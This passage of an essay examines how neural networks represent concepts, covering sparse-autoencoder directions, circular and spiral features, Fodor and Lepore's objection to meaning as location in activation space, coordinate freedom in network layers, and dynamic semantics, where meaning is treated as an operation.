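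These results make it unlikely that most of the directions are accidents of one training run. A match required a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The results are weaker evidence that the directions are fundamental. If a concept lay along a curve and some parts of the curve were much more common in the data, different autoencoders might place directions at those same parts. Peng and colleagues also leave tests on activations inside a working language model to later work.

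### Circles, spirals and shells

Other researchers have found features that do not fit the strong hypothesis. Lee and colleagues give these examples:

| Feature | Shape | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, months of the year | circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Position of a token in a sequence | concentric | GRU, a type of recurrent network |

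The concentric code, which Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024, conflicts most plainly with the hypothesis. For example, activations for one position might be spread over a sphere of radius 1, and those for the next position over a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre. Readings along any direction of length 1 would then run from −1 to 1 for the inner sphere and from −2 to 2 for the outer one, so no threshold separates them. Lengthening an activation changes which position it represents, so this code poses the same problem for directions as Black and colleagues' example of a cougar that turned into a cheetah. The outer sphere isn't convex, because the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, which isn't on the sphere. This code would therefore also violate Gärdenfors's criterion.

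Circles are a less direct counterexample, because they refute the claim that the day of the week is one direction but not the claim that each individual day is. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so each day can have its own direction. But the value along any one direction rises on one side of the circle and falls on the other, so it loses the order of the days. Representing the day of the week as a single quantity therefore takes two directions, and the values along them are not independent, because the point must stay on the circle.

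### Why a circle suits "three days later"

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). To move n days ahead, rotate the point by the angle α = 2πn/7:

(x, y) → (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α)

The same map works from every day, and rotations compose as they should. "Three days later" followed by "five days later" is eight sevenths of a turn, which leads to the same point as "one day later". Other codes for the days handle the operation differently:

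| Code | Numbers needed | "Three days later" | Result for Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven points on a line, from 0 to 6 | 1 | add 3 | 8, which is not a day |
| Seven perpendicular directions | 7 | move the activation to the axis three places on | Tuesday |
| Seven points on a circle | 2 | rotate by three sevenths of a turn | Tuesday |

Representing the days of the week as points on a line requires an extra rule for wrapping around at the end of the week. Seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, work, and the map from one day to another is linear, but they use more dimensions and place every day at the same distance from every other. A circle keeps neighbouring days close together and makes it simple to move from one day to another.

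On the location account, Monday and Thursday are points on the circle, but "three days later" has no such point. The operation account identifies it with the rotation that takes each day to the one three days later, or more exactly with the class of all maps that agree with that rotation at the seven points. A well-chosen arrangement of locations makes this operation easy to carry out. But finding a circle in a network does not show that the network computes the answer by rotation, because later layers could instead handle each pair of day and interval separately.

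A spiral would do something similar for numbers. Suppose the number k lies at the point (cos 2πk/10, sin 2πk/10, ck) on a spring-shaped curve, where the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. Adding n then rotates the point by n tenths of a turn and raises it by cn, which is an affine map. The spirals in real language models may not have exactly this form, but the example shows that a straight number line isn't the only convenient code for addition.

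### A circle of months from word counts

In March 2026 Prieto and colleagues showed that a circle of months can also arise without any such operation. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions. For each chunk of text, they recorded only which of these words occurred in it. They trained an autoencoder to compress each list to 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. By design, each word has a single direction in the compressed space.

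January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the other months also occur more often with nearby months than with distant ones. If the correlation between two months falls steadily with the distance between them around the year, the strongest patterns of variation, apart from all the months rising together, are a cosine and a sine wave around the year. Plotting the months on those two patterns gives a circle. Prieto and colleagues found this circle both in the word counts and in the directions the autoencoder had learned. A linear decoder recovered the presence of each month with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

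Interference is useful here, although the standard picture of superposition treats it as noise. "Christmas" has a direction similar to that of "December", so when both words occur, "December" helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". If the autoencoder has more dimensions, the directions for the months become perpendicular and the circle disappears, while Roman numerals stay in an ordered arrangement up to a higher number of dimensions.

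This is good evidence that a circle alone neither rules out one direction per month nor implies an operation such as "next month", which the autoencoder never had to compute. The autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, which has to use word order, so the result may explain how circles arise in language models but does not show what those models do with them.

Prieto and colleagues describe a second kind of circle that their explanation does not cover. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, a network can form a circle even though the training data contain no correlations between the numbers. Its directions encode the sines and cosines of angles rather than the presence of a word. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 94% when Prieto and colleagues removed everything except those directions, but it fell to 3% when they removed only those directions, so this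 circle is part of the computation. It can look just like the circle from word counts in a plot, and telling them apart requires checking the data for correlations and intervening on the network. Prieto and colleagues leave applying these checks to more complex models for future work.

### Curves from atomic features

Peng and colleagues replied to the curved examples in October 2026, arguing that correlations between feature activations are enough to produce curved structures, even if the feature directions are uncorrelated. For example, with three perpendicular feature directions, the activations can move from (1, 0, 0) through (½, ½, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then through (0, ½, ½) to (0, 0, 1), and back through (½, 0, ½). This path is a closed loop, although each feature's direction is fixed and only the strengths change. In Prieto and colleagues' months example, by contrast, the feature directions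 lean toward one another.

Peng and colleagues report that small sets of features from their sparse autoencoders recover curved structures for dates and colours, and that the colour features respond to colour codes, words and images. A curve and a set of atomic features can therefore both describe the same activations. This answers the objection that curves rule out atomic features, but it doesn't establish that the atomic features are more basic. Any curve is a weighted sum of directions if there are enough of them, so the reconstruction is informative only if a few features suffice and each means something by itself. In the example above, the order of the loop comes from which features are active together, not from the three directions alone.

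*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for treating the whole curve as the unit of meaning. One of its examples is a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire lists 23 sparse-autoencoder features that reconstruct this curve, with automatically generated labels such as 'words beginning with "Hor"' and 'the word "correlation"'. None of the labels mentions rhyme. Goodfire describes this as "shattering" a curved surface into pieces that seem unrelated. This is a fair criticism of interpreting the features one at a time, though better labels might solve part of the problem. Goodfire accepts that the features can reconstruct such surfaces, so it disagrees little with Peng and colleagues about the facts and mainly about whether the pieces or the whole should count as the representation.

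### Steering along a curve

Interventions can show whether the difference affects a network's output. Goodfire trained a small model on a simulation of a car in a valley. The model predicts the next image from the current state and an action. The activations for different positions of the car lay along a curved string. Moving an activation along this string moved the car smoothly over the hills in the predicted image. When the researchers instead moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place where the line crossed the string again. In this model, then, the curve represents the car's position, and the later layers mostly can't produce a coherent image from activations between distant points on it.

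Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied a similar question in the language model Llama 2 7B. A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, and Modell's description makes manifolds compatible with sums of directions. If z is a value such as a year, its contribution to the activation is

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + … + f_d(z)u_d

The directions u₁ to u_d are fixed, but the functions f₁ to f_d can be nonlinear, so φ(z) can trace a curve as z changes. The rest of the activation is added to φ(z), as in ordinary superposition. If there is only one direction and f₁(z) is proportional to z, the curve is a straight line. Some of the disagreement over curves is about the word "linear". Goodfire's "linear" view allows only directions whose strength gives the intensity of a concept, while Modell's version of the linear hypothesis requires only that linear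 readouts can recover the important information.

Modell's method finds functions of z that a linear readout can predict, then finds the directions that represent them. For 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, the most predictable function was close to the release year, which agrees with earlier reports of a linear direction for time. Other functions roughly separated the decades, which a single direction for the year does not capture. For places in the United States, some functions distinguished individual states.

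Modell tested whether Llama uses the curve for time by adding 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of a title, for each target year z, and measuring how often the model gave a release year within two years of the target. Across 1,400 works, the effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, fell sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. Success also depended heavily on the target year. This is causal evidence that the curve affects the model's answers. But Modell compared the results with the unsteered model, not with steering along a straight line, so they do not show that Llama needs the curve in the way that Goodfire's small model does.

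## Whether a location means the same thing in another network

The regions, directions and curves described so far each belong to a single network. Modell found a curve for years in Llama 2 7B. Another language model may have a different number of units in each layer, and the location account needs a rule for when a curve in that model also represents years. In 1992 Fodor and Lepore argued that Churchland's theory of concepts as regions has no such rule.

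### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate their objection and respond to Churchland's answer. The objection has five steps:

1. A concept is a place in a space whose dimensions stand for properties. In a space for faces, for example, a position along one dimension might give the width of the nose.
2. Two people have similar concepts if the concepts lie at similar places.
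3. Places are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions.
4. Nothing guarantees that two people's spaces have the same dimensions, because a person's dimensions depend on what that person believes.
5. The theory therefore doesn't settle when two people have the same concept, or even similar ones.

Shared dimensions are needed because nearness in such a space is informative only once we know what the dimensions stand for. If we replaced nose width with the person's body weight, faces that look alike would no longer lie close together.

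Fodor and Lepore show how easily dimensions can differ with the example of two people who have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, and the theory leaves open how much this matters. People who share all their dimensions may also weight them differently. For example, one may think that philosophers should be well read but engineers needn't be, while the other thinks the reverse.

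Churchland can say that causes give the dimensions their content. For example, one dimension stands for redness because red things move the activation along it. Fodor and Lepore reply that if causes are enough for redness, they should also be enough for the concept of a dog, and then the concept's location in the space isn't needed to explain its content. But someone could accept that causes ground every representation and still use locations to say which representations are alike.

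### Churchland's reply and the Laakso–Cottrell experiment

The entry on connectionism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more physical version of the objection. Brains have different numbers of neurons, connected in different ways, so their activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Churchland answered this version in 1998 by citing work that Laakso and Cottrell published in full in 2000.

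Laakso and Cottrell compare distances instead of positions. One gives the same inputs to both networks, lists the distances between every pair of activations in each network, and measures how closely the two lists agree. For example, suppose that three inputs produce these activations:

| Input | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| p | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| q | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 7) |
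| r | (0, 4) | (1, 9, 1) |

In the first network, the distances from p to q, p to r and q to r are 3, 4 and 5. In the second, they are 6, 8 and 10. The two lists of distances are perfectly correlated, even though no unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other.

An earlier paper of theirs, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reports that different networks trained on the same categorisation task developed similar hidden representations, even when they had different numbers of hidden units and received the inputs in different codes. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) developed the same kind of comparison for neuroscience, where a model's units are hard to match with the channels of a brain recording. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes later comparisons between languages, between individuals, and between humans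 and other primates.

If the dimensions are units, these results refute the third step of the objection. Two networks can represent the same inputs as similar without sharing any dimensions, and we can measure how closely their patterns of similarity match.

### Similar activations and similar contents

Fodor and Lepore respond that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of an activation space are units, whereas those of a semantic space are properties that someone attributes to things. A method for comparing the states of brains with different numbers of neurons compares the contents of those states only if similar states have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore find no argument in Churchland that they do.

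They also give a counterexample in which my concept of a rock consists of positions on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same positions on those three, but you also have a dimension for animacy, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. My space fits exactly inside yours, but our concepts of a rock don't seem alike. Neurons pose a similar problem. If a pattern of activity in a small brain causes flight, the same neurons could have the same pattern inside a larger brain without causing flight, because the effect depends on what else they connect to.

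Both examples are objections to Churchland's description of the method, in which a smaller space fits inside a larger one. Laakso and Cottrell's measure doesn't require that fit, and it could detect the disagreement about rocks if your view of rocks changed how far their activations are from those for turtles and other things. The flight example is a harder objection to the location account, because the activations could keep all their relative distances and still have different effects, as the activation for "toggle" does when later layers process it differently.

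Fodor and Lepore are also right that distances alone don't establish which states in two networks have the same content. In the light-switch network, "on" is +1 and "off" is −1, so the distance between them is 2. Exchanging the two states would leave that distance unchanged, so it can't be used to identify which state is "on". Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because both networks receive the same inputs, which lets them pair the activations that each input produces. They then use distances to measure how well the rest of the arrangement agrees.

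Even with matched inputs, two people's activations may differ because they know different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Calvo Garzón's example of the concept of a grandmother. People's grandmothers have different names, faces and characters, so their activations for the concept may have little in common. The encyclopedia describes this as a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relationships between brain states. It is therefore also a problem for an operation account that counts every effect of a state as part of its meaning.

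Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity of content would be enough even if we could measure it. If Nixon were comatose on his deathbed, his state would be similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" would still be false. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without, yet animals need to respond to them differently. These examples are a good reason not to assume that nearby points have the same content, but they are a weaker objection to regions with boundaries, since two nearby points can lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

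### The same function in different coordinates

A modern form of the objection applies even when two networks have the same number of units. Suppose that a layer produces the activation h and the next step computes y = Wh. Let D be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear map that another linear map, D⁻¹, can undo. Now replace h with h′ = Dh and W with W′ = WD⁻¹. The output is the same as before:

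W′h′ = WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

For example, let D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which sends (x, y) to (x + y, y). If W has weights (2, 3), its output is 2x + 3y. The new weights are (2, 1), so the new output is 2(x + y) + y, which equals 2x + 3y.

The angles change, however. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. D leaves (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), which raises the cosine to 1/√2, or about 0.71. If cosine measured similarity of meaning, D would have made two unrelated activations quite similar without changing what the network computes.

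The nearest prototype can change too. Suppose that (1, 0) is the prototype for "cat" and (0, 1) is the prototype for "dog". The activation (1, 0.6) is closer to "cat", at a distance of 0.6 compared with about 1.08 for "dog". After the change, the activation lies at (1.6, 0.6) and is closer to "dog", at a distance of about 0.72 compared with 0.85 for "cat". Any such change preserves straight lines and midpoints, so a convex region remains convex. Gärdenfors's convexity criterion is therefore more robust to these changes than the prototype theory that often motivates it.

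Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such changes in the layer just before the final linear classifier of two trained image classifiers. Both networks' predictions stayed the same, as the algebra guarantees.

| Training data | Mean change in cosine | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (handwritten numerals) | 0.133 | 0.721 |
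| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.050 | 0.723 |

The overlap here is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Cain interprets 0.72 to mean that about 28% of the neighbours changed, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about eight members, so about two in ten changed. The size of the effect also depends on the experimenter's choice of D. These experiments illustrate a mathematical possibility but do not measure how much the geometry of separately trained networks differs.

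One way to remove the ambiguity is to agree on standard coordinates. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If we whiten both h and Dh, the results differ at most by a rotation or a reflection, so the cosines between activations are the same in both. But the rescaling depends on the inputs used to measure the variation, and whitening gives a rare, unimportant direction as much weight as a common, important one.

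### Which changes a working network allows

Cain concludes that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map. This is correct for a layer followed only by a linear step, but other parts of a network restrict the choice of map.

ReLU is one such restriction, because it acts on each unit separately. A layer that computes h = ReLU(z) can produce Dh without an additional step only if changing z can give the same result. The D above doesn't allow this. If z = (1, −1), applying ReLU and then D gives (1, 0), but applying D and then ReLU gives (0, 0). The only linear changes of coordinates that work for every z reorder the units or multiply each one by a positive number. Multiplication works because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s, and the next layer can divide by s.

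This smaller freedom is still enough to change angles. If two inputs give the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), their cosine is 0.8. Multiplying the first unit by 10 gives (10, 2) and (20, 1), with a cosine of about 0.99. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that spare units allow further changes, such as adding a unit that has no effect on the output, or replacing a unit with two copies that split its outgoing weight between them. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes acts on the activations only by adding, duplicating and scaling features, or by reversing these steps.

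Normalisation limits which transformations of the residual stream a transformer's weights can compensate for. The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token, to which every layer adds its results. Layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, so without normalisation one could apply any invertible matrix to the whole stream and adjust the weights to compensate. But in many transformers, each layer first divides the activation by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. A rotation doesn't change length, so the weights can still compensate for it. The matrix D above makes (0, 1) longer but not (1, 0), so the division affects them differently, and no fixed matrix can correct for this at every activation. That leaves rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, all of which preserve cosines. Some transformers also subtract the average of the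 entries before dividing. The average then has no effect on later steps, so the network fixes only the cosines measured after the subtraction.

Attention allows more freedom, but only at certain sites. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each token it can draw on. The dot product of the query and a key, q·k, is the score that determines how much information the head takes from the key's token. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves these scores unchanged.

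With the same D, a query (x, y) becomes (x + y, y) and a key (x, y) becomes (x, y − x). For q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. After the change, q is (3, 2) and k is (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. But the perpendicular keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of about −0.71.

This freedom does not extend to the residual stream. Only the query and key weights have changed, and the scores are the same, so the head adds exactly the same numbers to the stream. A claim about angles between keys may therefore depend on arbitrary coordinates in a way that the same kind of claim about the residual stream does not. Many models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates to encode a token's position. Yao and colleagues show that this reduces the freedom, but the cosines can still change because each pair can be scaled by a different amount.

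The choice can have practical effects. KeyDiff is a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues note that two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens under this rule. They do not dispute that the method works, but they object to using the angles to explain it. They propose a distance that all the versions share:

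d(k₁, k₂)² = the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries that the model produces.

We can measure the distance between two keys by how much the attention score would change, on average, if one replaced the other. Keys with similar effects on attention are then close together. The change of coordinates preserves these distances because they depend on how the model uses the keys.

### Displacements, probes and equivalence groups

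Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A researcher should therefore state an equivalence group, which is a set of changes of coordinates that one can combine and undo, and that count as changes of description only. The claim should remain true under all of them. For linear and affine structure, three groups are especially useful:

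| Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible affine map | straight lines, midpoints, flat boundaries | a linear probe can separate past from future |
| rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | also angles between displacements and ratios of distances | "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck" |
| rotations, reflections and shifts | also distances | a steering vector has length 4 |

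The group must include every change that the architecture allows at that site. A claim that fails under one of those changes isn't about the function the model computes, because another set of weights with the same function would make it false. Researchers can choose a larger group, which makes the claim stronger because it has to hold under more changes.

A claim must also specify what kind of object it is about. A displacement between two activations, such as the vector from "man" to "woman", has as many entries as a linear probe has weights, but the two transform differently. If every activation h becomes Dh, a displacement v becomes Dv, while a probe w must become (D⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

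| Original list | As a displacement, after D | As a probe, after D |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

As a probe, (0, 1) reads the second coordinate, which D does not change, so the probe stays the same. As a displacement, (0, 1) adds to the second coordinate, and D turns this into an addition to both coordinates. So if probing and averaging differences produce the same list of numbers, they have found the same direction only relative to a choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that, in spaces of two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into nonzero displacements works under every invertible linear map. An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, provides a rule that works only under maps that preserve that inner product.

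Yao and colleagues cite an example of this mix-up, a 2024 study by Bhalla and colleagues that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to activations and compares the two by cosine. Yao and colleagues argue that a successful probe supports a claim about readings, but that using its weights as a displacement requires an assumption about geometry. They do not claim that such interventions fail.

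One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about an actual system. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that researchers must show that the angles recur across training runs before making a more general claim. This seems right, and it makes the modern objection partly empirical, because the other possible coordinates would matter much less if separately trained networks always learned the same angles.

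### Matching spaces through shared examples

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* develops methods for translating between networks. In its hypothetical example, one model represents a fluffy Persian cat with 512 numbers and another uses 2,048, so the two lists cannot be compared entry by entry. The thesis's first method, relative representations, replaces each activation with its similarities to the activations of a chosen set of shared examples, called anchors.

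For example, suppose the anchors' activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network, and a third input has the activation (3, 4). Its cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second network that rotates everything by 90 degrees has anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and puts the third input at (−4, 3). The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8, so the same pair of numbers describes the input in both networks. If the second network instead applied the matrix D from earlier, the cosines would be about 0.87 and 0.96. The method therefore works if the networks differ only by rotation and scaling, but a more general change of coordinates would change the cosines.

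The thesis reports "zero-shot stitching", which connects the first part of one network to the last part of another without training them together. This is better evidence of a usable match than a correlation between distances, because the second network's part has to run on the first one's output. Other methods in the thesis use distances, spectral structure or distributions instead of angles. This variety fits Yao and colleagues' view that the idea of a representation doesn't specify a single notion of sameness.

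All these methods need someone to identify corresponding items across the networks, which the thesis treats as basic. They show that one can often extend a partial match to new inputs, which Fodor and Lepore's objection gives no reason to expect. But they start from a match of content, so they cannot explain what makes two activations correspond.

### Whether training favours one geometry

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that different networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. If they are right, training may provide the common space that Fodor and Lepore thought was missing.

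Yao and colleagues reply that whether the hypothesis is true depends on the equivalence group, the set of transformations that count as redescriptions. If any invertible linear map counts, convergence can be trivial. An invertible matrix can map any three linearly independent activations in a three-dimensional space to any other such three, so all pairs of networks would match perfectly on three such inputs. If only rotations, reflections and shifts count, the distances between activations would have to be identical in models of different sizes, which is too much to expect. Existing tests mostly use neighbours or angles and so fall between these extremes, but the choice of group comes from the measure, not the hypothesis.

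Researchers disagree about how to measure similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing measures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how comparing similarity patterns can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism, which may explain contradictory findings about deep networks and primate vision. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds only weak evidence that brains and AI systems naturally converge.

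Theiss and colleagues use a small example to test whether networks that share a task also share a geometry. The task is XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training from random weights produced six different ReLU networks, each with two hidden units. These networks belong to two families that compute different functions, which agree on the task's four inputs but differ elsewhere. For each network, Theiss and colleagues calculated the dot product between every pair of activations. The patterns of dot products were almost uncorrelated between the families.

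With more hidden units, networks can compute exactly the same function and have almost uncorrelated patterns, or compute different functions and have very similar ones. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and sufficiently varied test inputs, adding hidden units can bring the correlation with any chosen pattern arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the function. For ten inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough. This is also a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's approach, because distances depend on the same dot products. The proof shows only that such networks are possible, and training may rarely produce such extreme cases.

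Their last result suggests why it might not. Many training methods penalise large weights. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights have length 4 and its outgoing weights have length 1, so the sum of their squares is 17. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged and reduces the sum to 8, the lowest value this kind of rescaling can reach. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight versions of a function have the same pattern of dot products, whatever the size of the network. Features that have no effect on the output disappear, and the weight of each remaining feature depends on its contribution to the function.

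This is the best answer to the objection so far, since it gives a reason for two networks to share angles and distances. It covers only one hidden layer, and a penalty on large weights does not guarantee that training finds the smallest ones. It also fixes the geometry for a function, not for a task, so the two families of XOR networks would still differ. Theiss and colleagues add that, contrary to some explanations of convergence, harder tasks do not necessarily leave less room for variation, because the networks trained on them are usually larger too.

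### An equivalence class of arrangements

The objection refutes the simplest version of the location account, in which a content is a particular set of coordinates. It doesn't refute a more modest version, in which a content is a position in a pattern and two patterns are the same if an allowed change of coordinates turns one into the other. Some defenders of the location account already hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shea's 2007 proposal that the relationships between clusters of activations, not the activations themselves, carry content.

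Such a pattern is an equivalence class of arrangements of activations. The transformations only determine which arrangements belong together, so the pattern isn't yet a class of transformations. In the light switch example, if a second network codes on as 0 and off as 1, the map x → (1 − x)/2 translates the first network's states into the second's, but neither network carries out this map. Each network does carry out its own version of "toggle" when the command arrives, x → −x in the first and x → 1 − x in the second. Translating between the codes shows that these are the same operation, so an operation, like a location, needs a rule for recognising it in another network.

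## Meaning as an operation on states

The idea that a meaning is an operation comes from the study of conversation. Philosophers have often explained the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is true. Dynamic semantics replaces these conditions with the change the sentence makes to a body of information, which is the state here. Partee (2015) credits Irene Heim's 1982 dissertation with introducing this idea, under the name "context-change potential", in work that also solved puzzles about pronouns and the difference between "a" and "the".

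### Updating four possible worlds

In Veltman's *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996), an information state is the set of possible worlds that a person's information leaves open. With two basic sentences, "It is raining" and "It is cold", there are four worlds:

- w₁: raining and cold
- w₂: raining and not cold
- w₃: dry and cold
- w₄: dry and not cold

Someone who knows nothing about the weather is in the state {w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄}. "It is raining" keeps only the rainy worlds, which gives {w₁, w₂}. "It is not cold" then removes the worlds that "It is cold" would have kept, which leaves {w₂}. An empty state means the person's information has become contradictory.

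"Might" follows a different rule. "It might not be raining" is a test that leaves the state alone if it contains at least one dry world, and empties it otherwise. The order of two sentences can therefore matter:

| | "It might not be raining. It is raining." | "It is raining. It might not be raining." |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄} | {w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄} |
| After the first sentence | {w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄} | {w₁, w₂} |
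| After the second sentence | {w₁, w₂} | empty |

Veltman grants that many sentences don't need a dynamic meaning. In his system, a sentence without "might" always keeps only the worlds in one fixed set, so that set can serve as its meaning. No set of worlds can serve as the meaning of "It might not be raining", because whether it might be dry depends on what a person knows and not only on the weather.

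However, a set of information states can determine the update for "might". Every update in this system has three properties: it never adds worlds, repeating it changes nothing, and removing worlds from the starting state never adds worlds to the result. If a sentence updates state σ to σ′, then σ′ lies inside σ and the same sentence leaves σ′ unchanged. By the third property, any other part of σ that the sentence leaves unchanged lies inside σ′. So σ′ is the largest part of σ that the sentence leaves unchanged, and the set of all unchanged states determines the update. A defender of locations can therefore treat even "might" as a region, though in a space whose points are information states. This does not work for "toggle" from the light-switch example, which leaves neither position of the switch unchanged.

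The linguistic evidence about order is also mixed. In *Veltman's Epistemic modals*, Rothschild doubts that the order effect has important empirical consequences. He cites Yalcin's observation that "Suppose it's raining and it might not be raining" sounds wrong in either order, although "Suppose it's raining and I don't know it's raining" is fine. This supports treating "might" as a test on information but gives little reason to think that order matters. Dekker (2009), in *Meaning, Reference and Modality*, lists other pairs, such as "Max turned off the light. The room was pitch dark", which becomes odd when reversed. But listeners may assume that a speaker reports events in the order they happened, without that order being part of what either sentence means.

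### "A man comes in. He sees a dog."

Pronouns provide a better argument for treating meaning as an operation. Standard logic translates "A man comes in" as "there is an x such that x is a man and x comes in". The variable x is bound only within that formula, so a "he" in the next sentence can't be translated as x. A single formula can translate both sentences, but then the meaning of the whole is not built from the meaning of the first sentence.

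Stokhof and Groenendijk (1991), in *Dynamic predicate logic*, solved this by treating "there is an x" as an instruction to a computer. The instruction replaces the value in a register called x with an arbitrary new one, and the rest of the sentence tests that value (*Dynamic Semantics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Suppose Al and Bo both come in, but only Bo sees a dog. After the first sentence, x may contain Al or Bo. The second sentence tests what is in x, and only Bo passes.

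The meaning of the two sentences together is one operation followed by the other. A truth condition could not replace these operations, because it specifies only that some man came in and not which men "he" could refer to. Dekker quotes Groenendijk and Stokhof restricting their theory to how sentences pass on possible antecedents for later pronouns. Their theory strongly supports treating meaning as an operation in that area, but it doesn't cover everything a sentence means.

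### Adjectives as matrices

Neural networks compute with lists of numbers, so the models of meaning most similar to their operations are those in which words act on vectors. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) explains the limitation that such models address. One can represent each word by a vector that summarises the contexts in which it occurs, and a phrase by the sum of its words' vectors, but the sum contains no information about how the words combine. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum.

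In 2010 Baroni and Zamparelli proposed that nouns are vectors and adjectives are matrices that turn one noun vector into another. The noun vector is the state in this model. As a small invented example, let the first number in a noun's vector measure how often the noun occurs near "shoot", and the second how often it occurs near "plastic". Let "fake" be the matrix

F = [[0.1, 0], [0.5, 2]], which sends (x, y) to (0.1x, 0.5x + 2y).

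If "gun" is (10, 2), then "fake gun" is (1, 5 + 4) = (1, 9). It has lost most of its association with shooting and become more plastic. Adding the vector (−9, 7) has the same effect on "gun", but the two treatments of "fake" differ for other nouns:

| Noun | Original vector | After multiplying by F | After adding (−9, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gun | (10, 2) | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |
| flower | (0, 4) | (0, 8) | (−9, 11) |

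The addition removes an association with shooting from flowers, which never had one, whereas the matrix can change each noun in proportion to the associations it already has.

Baroni and Zamparelli learned a separate matrix for each of 36 adjectives. They collected vectors for nouns and whole phrases from a large body of text, then used regression to find the matrix that best turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. On phrases left out of training, the matrices predicted the phrase's vector better than adding the words' vectors or multiplying them entry by entry, though addition came fairly close and many of the predictions were poor. The results support treating adjectives as operations, but they are also evidence that positions carry information about meaning, because the researchers measured success by how close each prediction came to the phrase's observed position.

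Rudolph and Giesbrecht, also in 2010, went further and represented every word as a square matrix and a phrase as the product of its words' matrices. One can then picture a reader's mental state as a vector that each word transforms in turn. The commands for the light switch fit this format if we write the state x as the pair (x, 1). "Toggle" becomes [[−1, 0], [0, 1]] and "set on" becomes [[0, 1], [0, 1]]. With the later command's matrix on the left, "toggle, then set on" has the same product as "set on" alone, while "set on, then toggle" gives [[0, −1], [0, 1]], which is "set off". The product depends on the order of the words but not on how they are grouped. Ignoring grouping is a weakness because "old men and women" has two readings, depending on whether "old" applies to the women, but only one matrix product.

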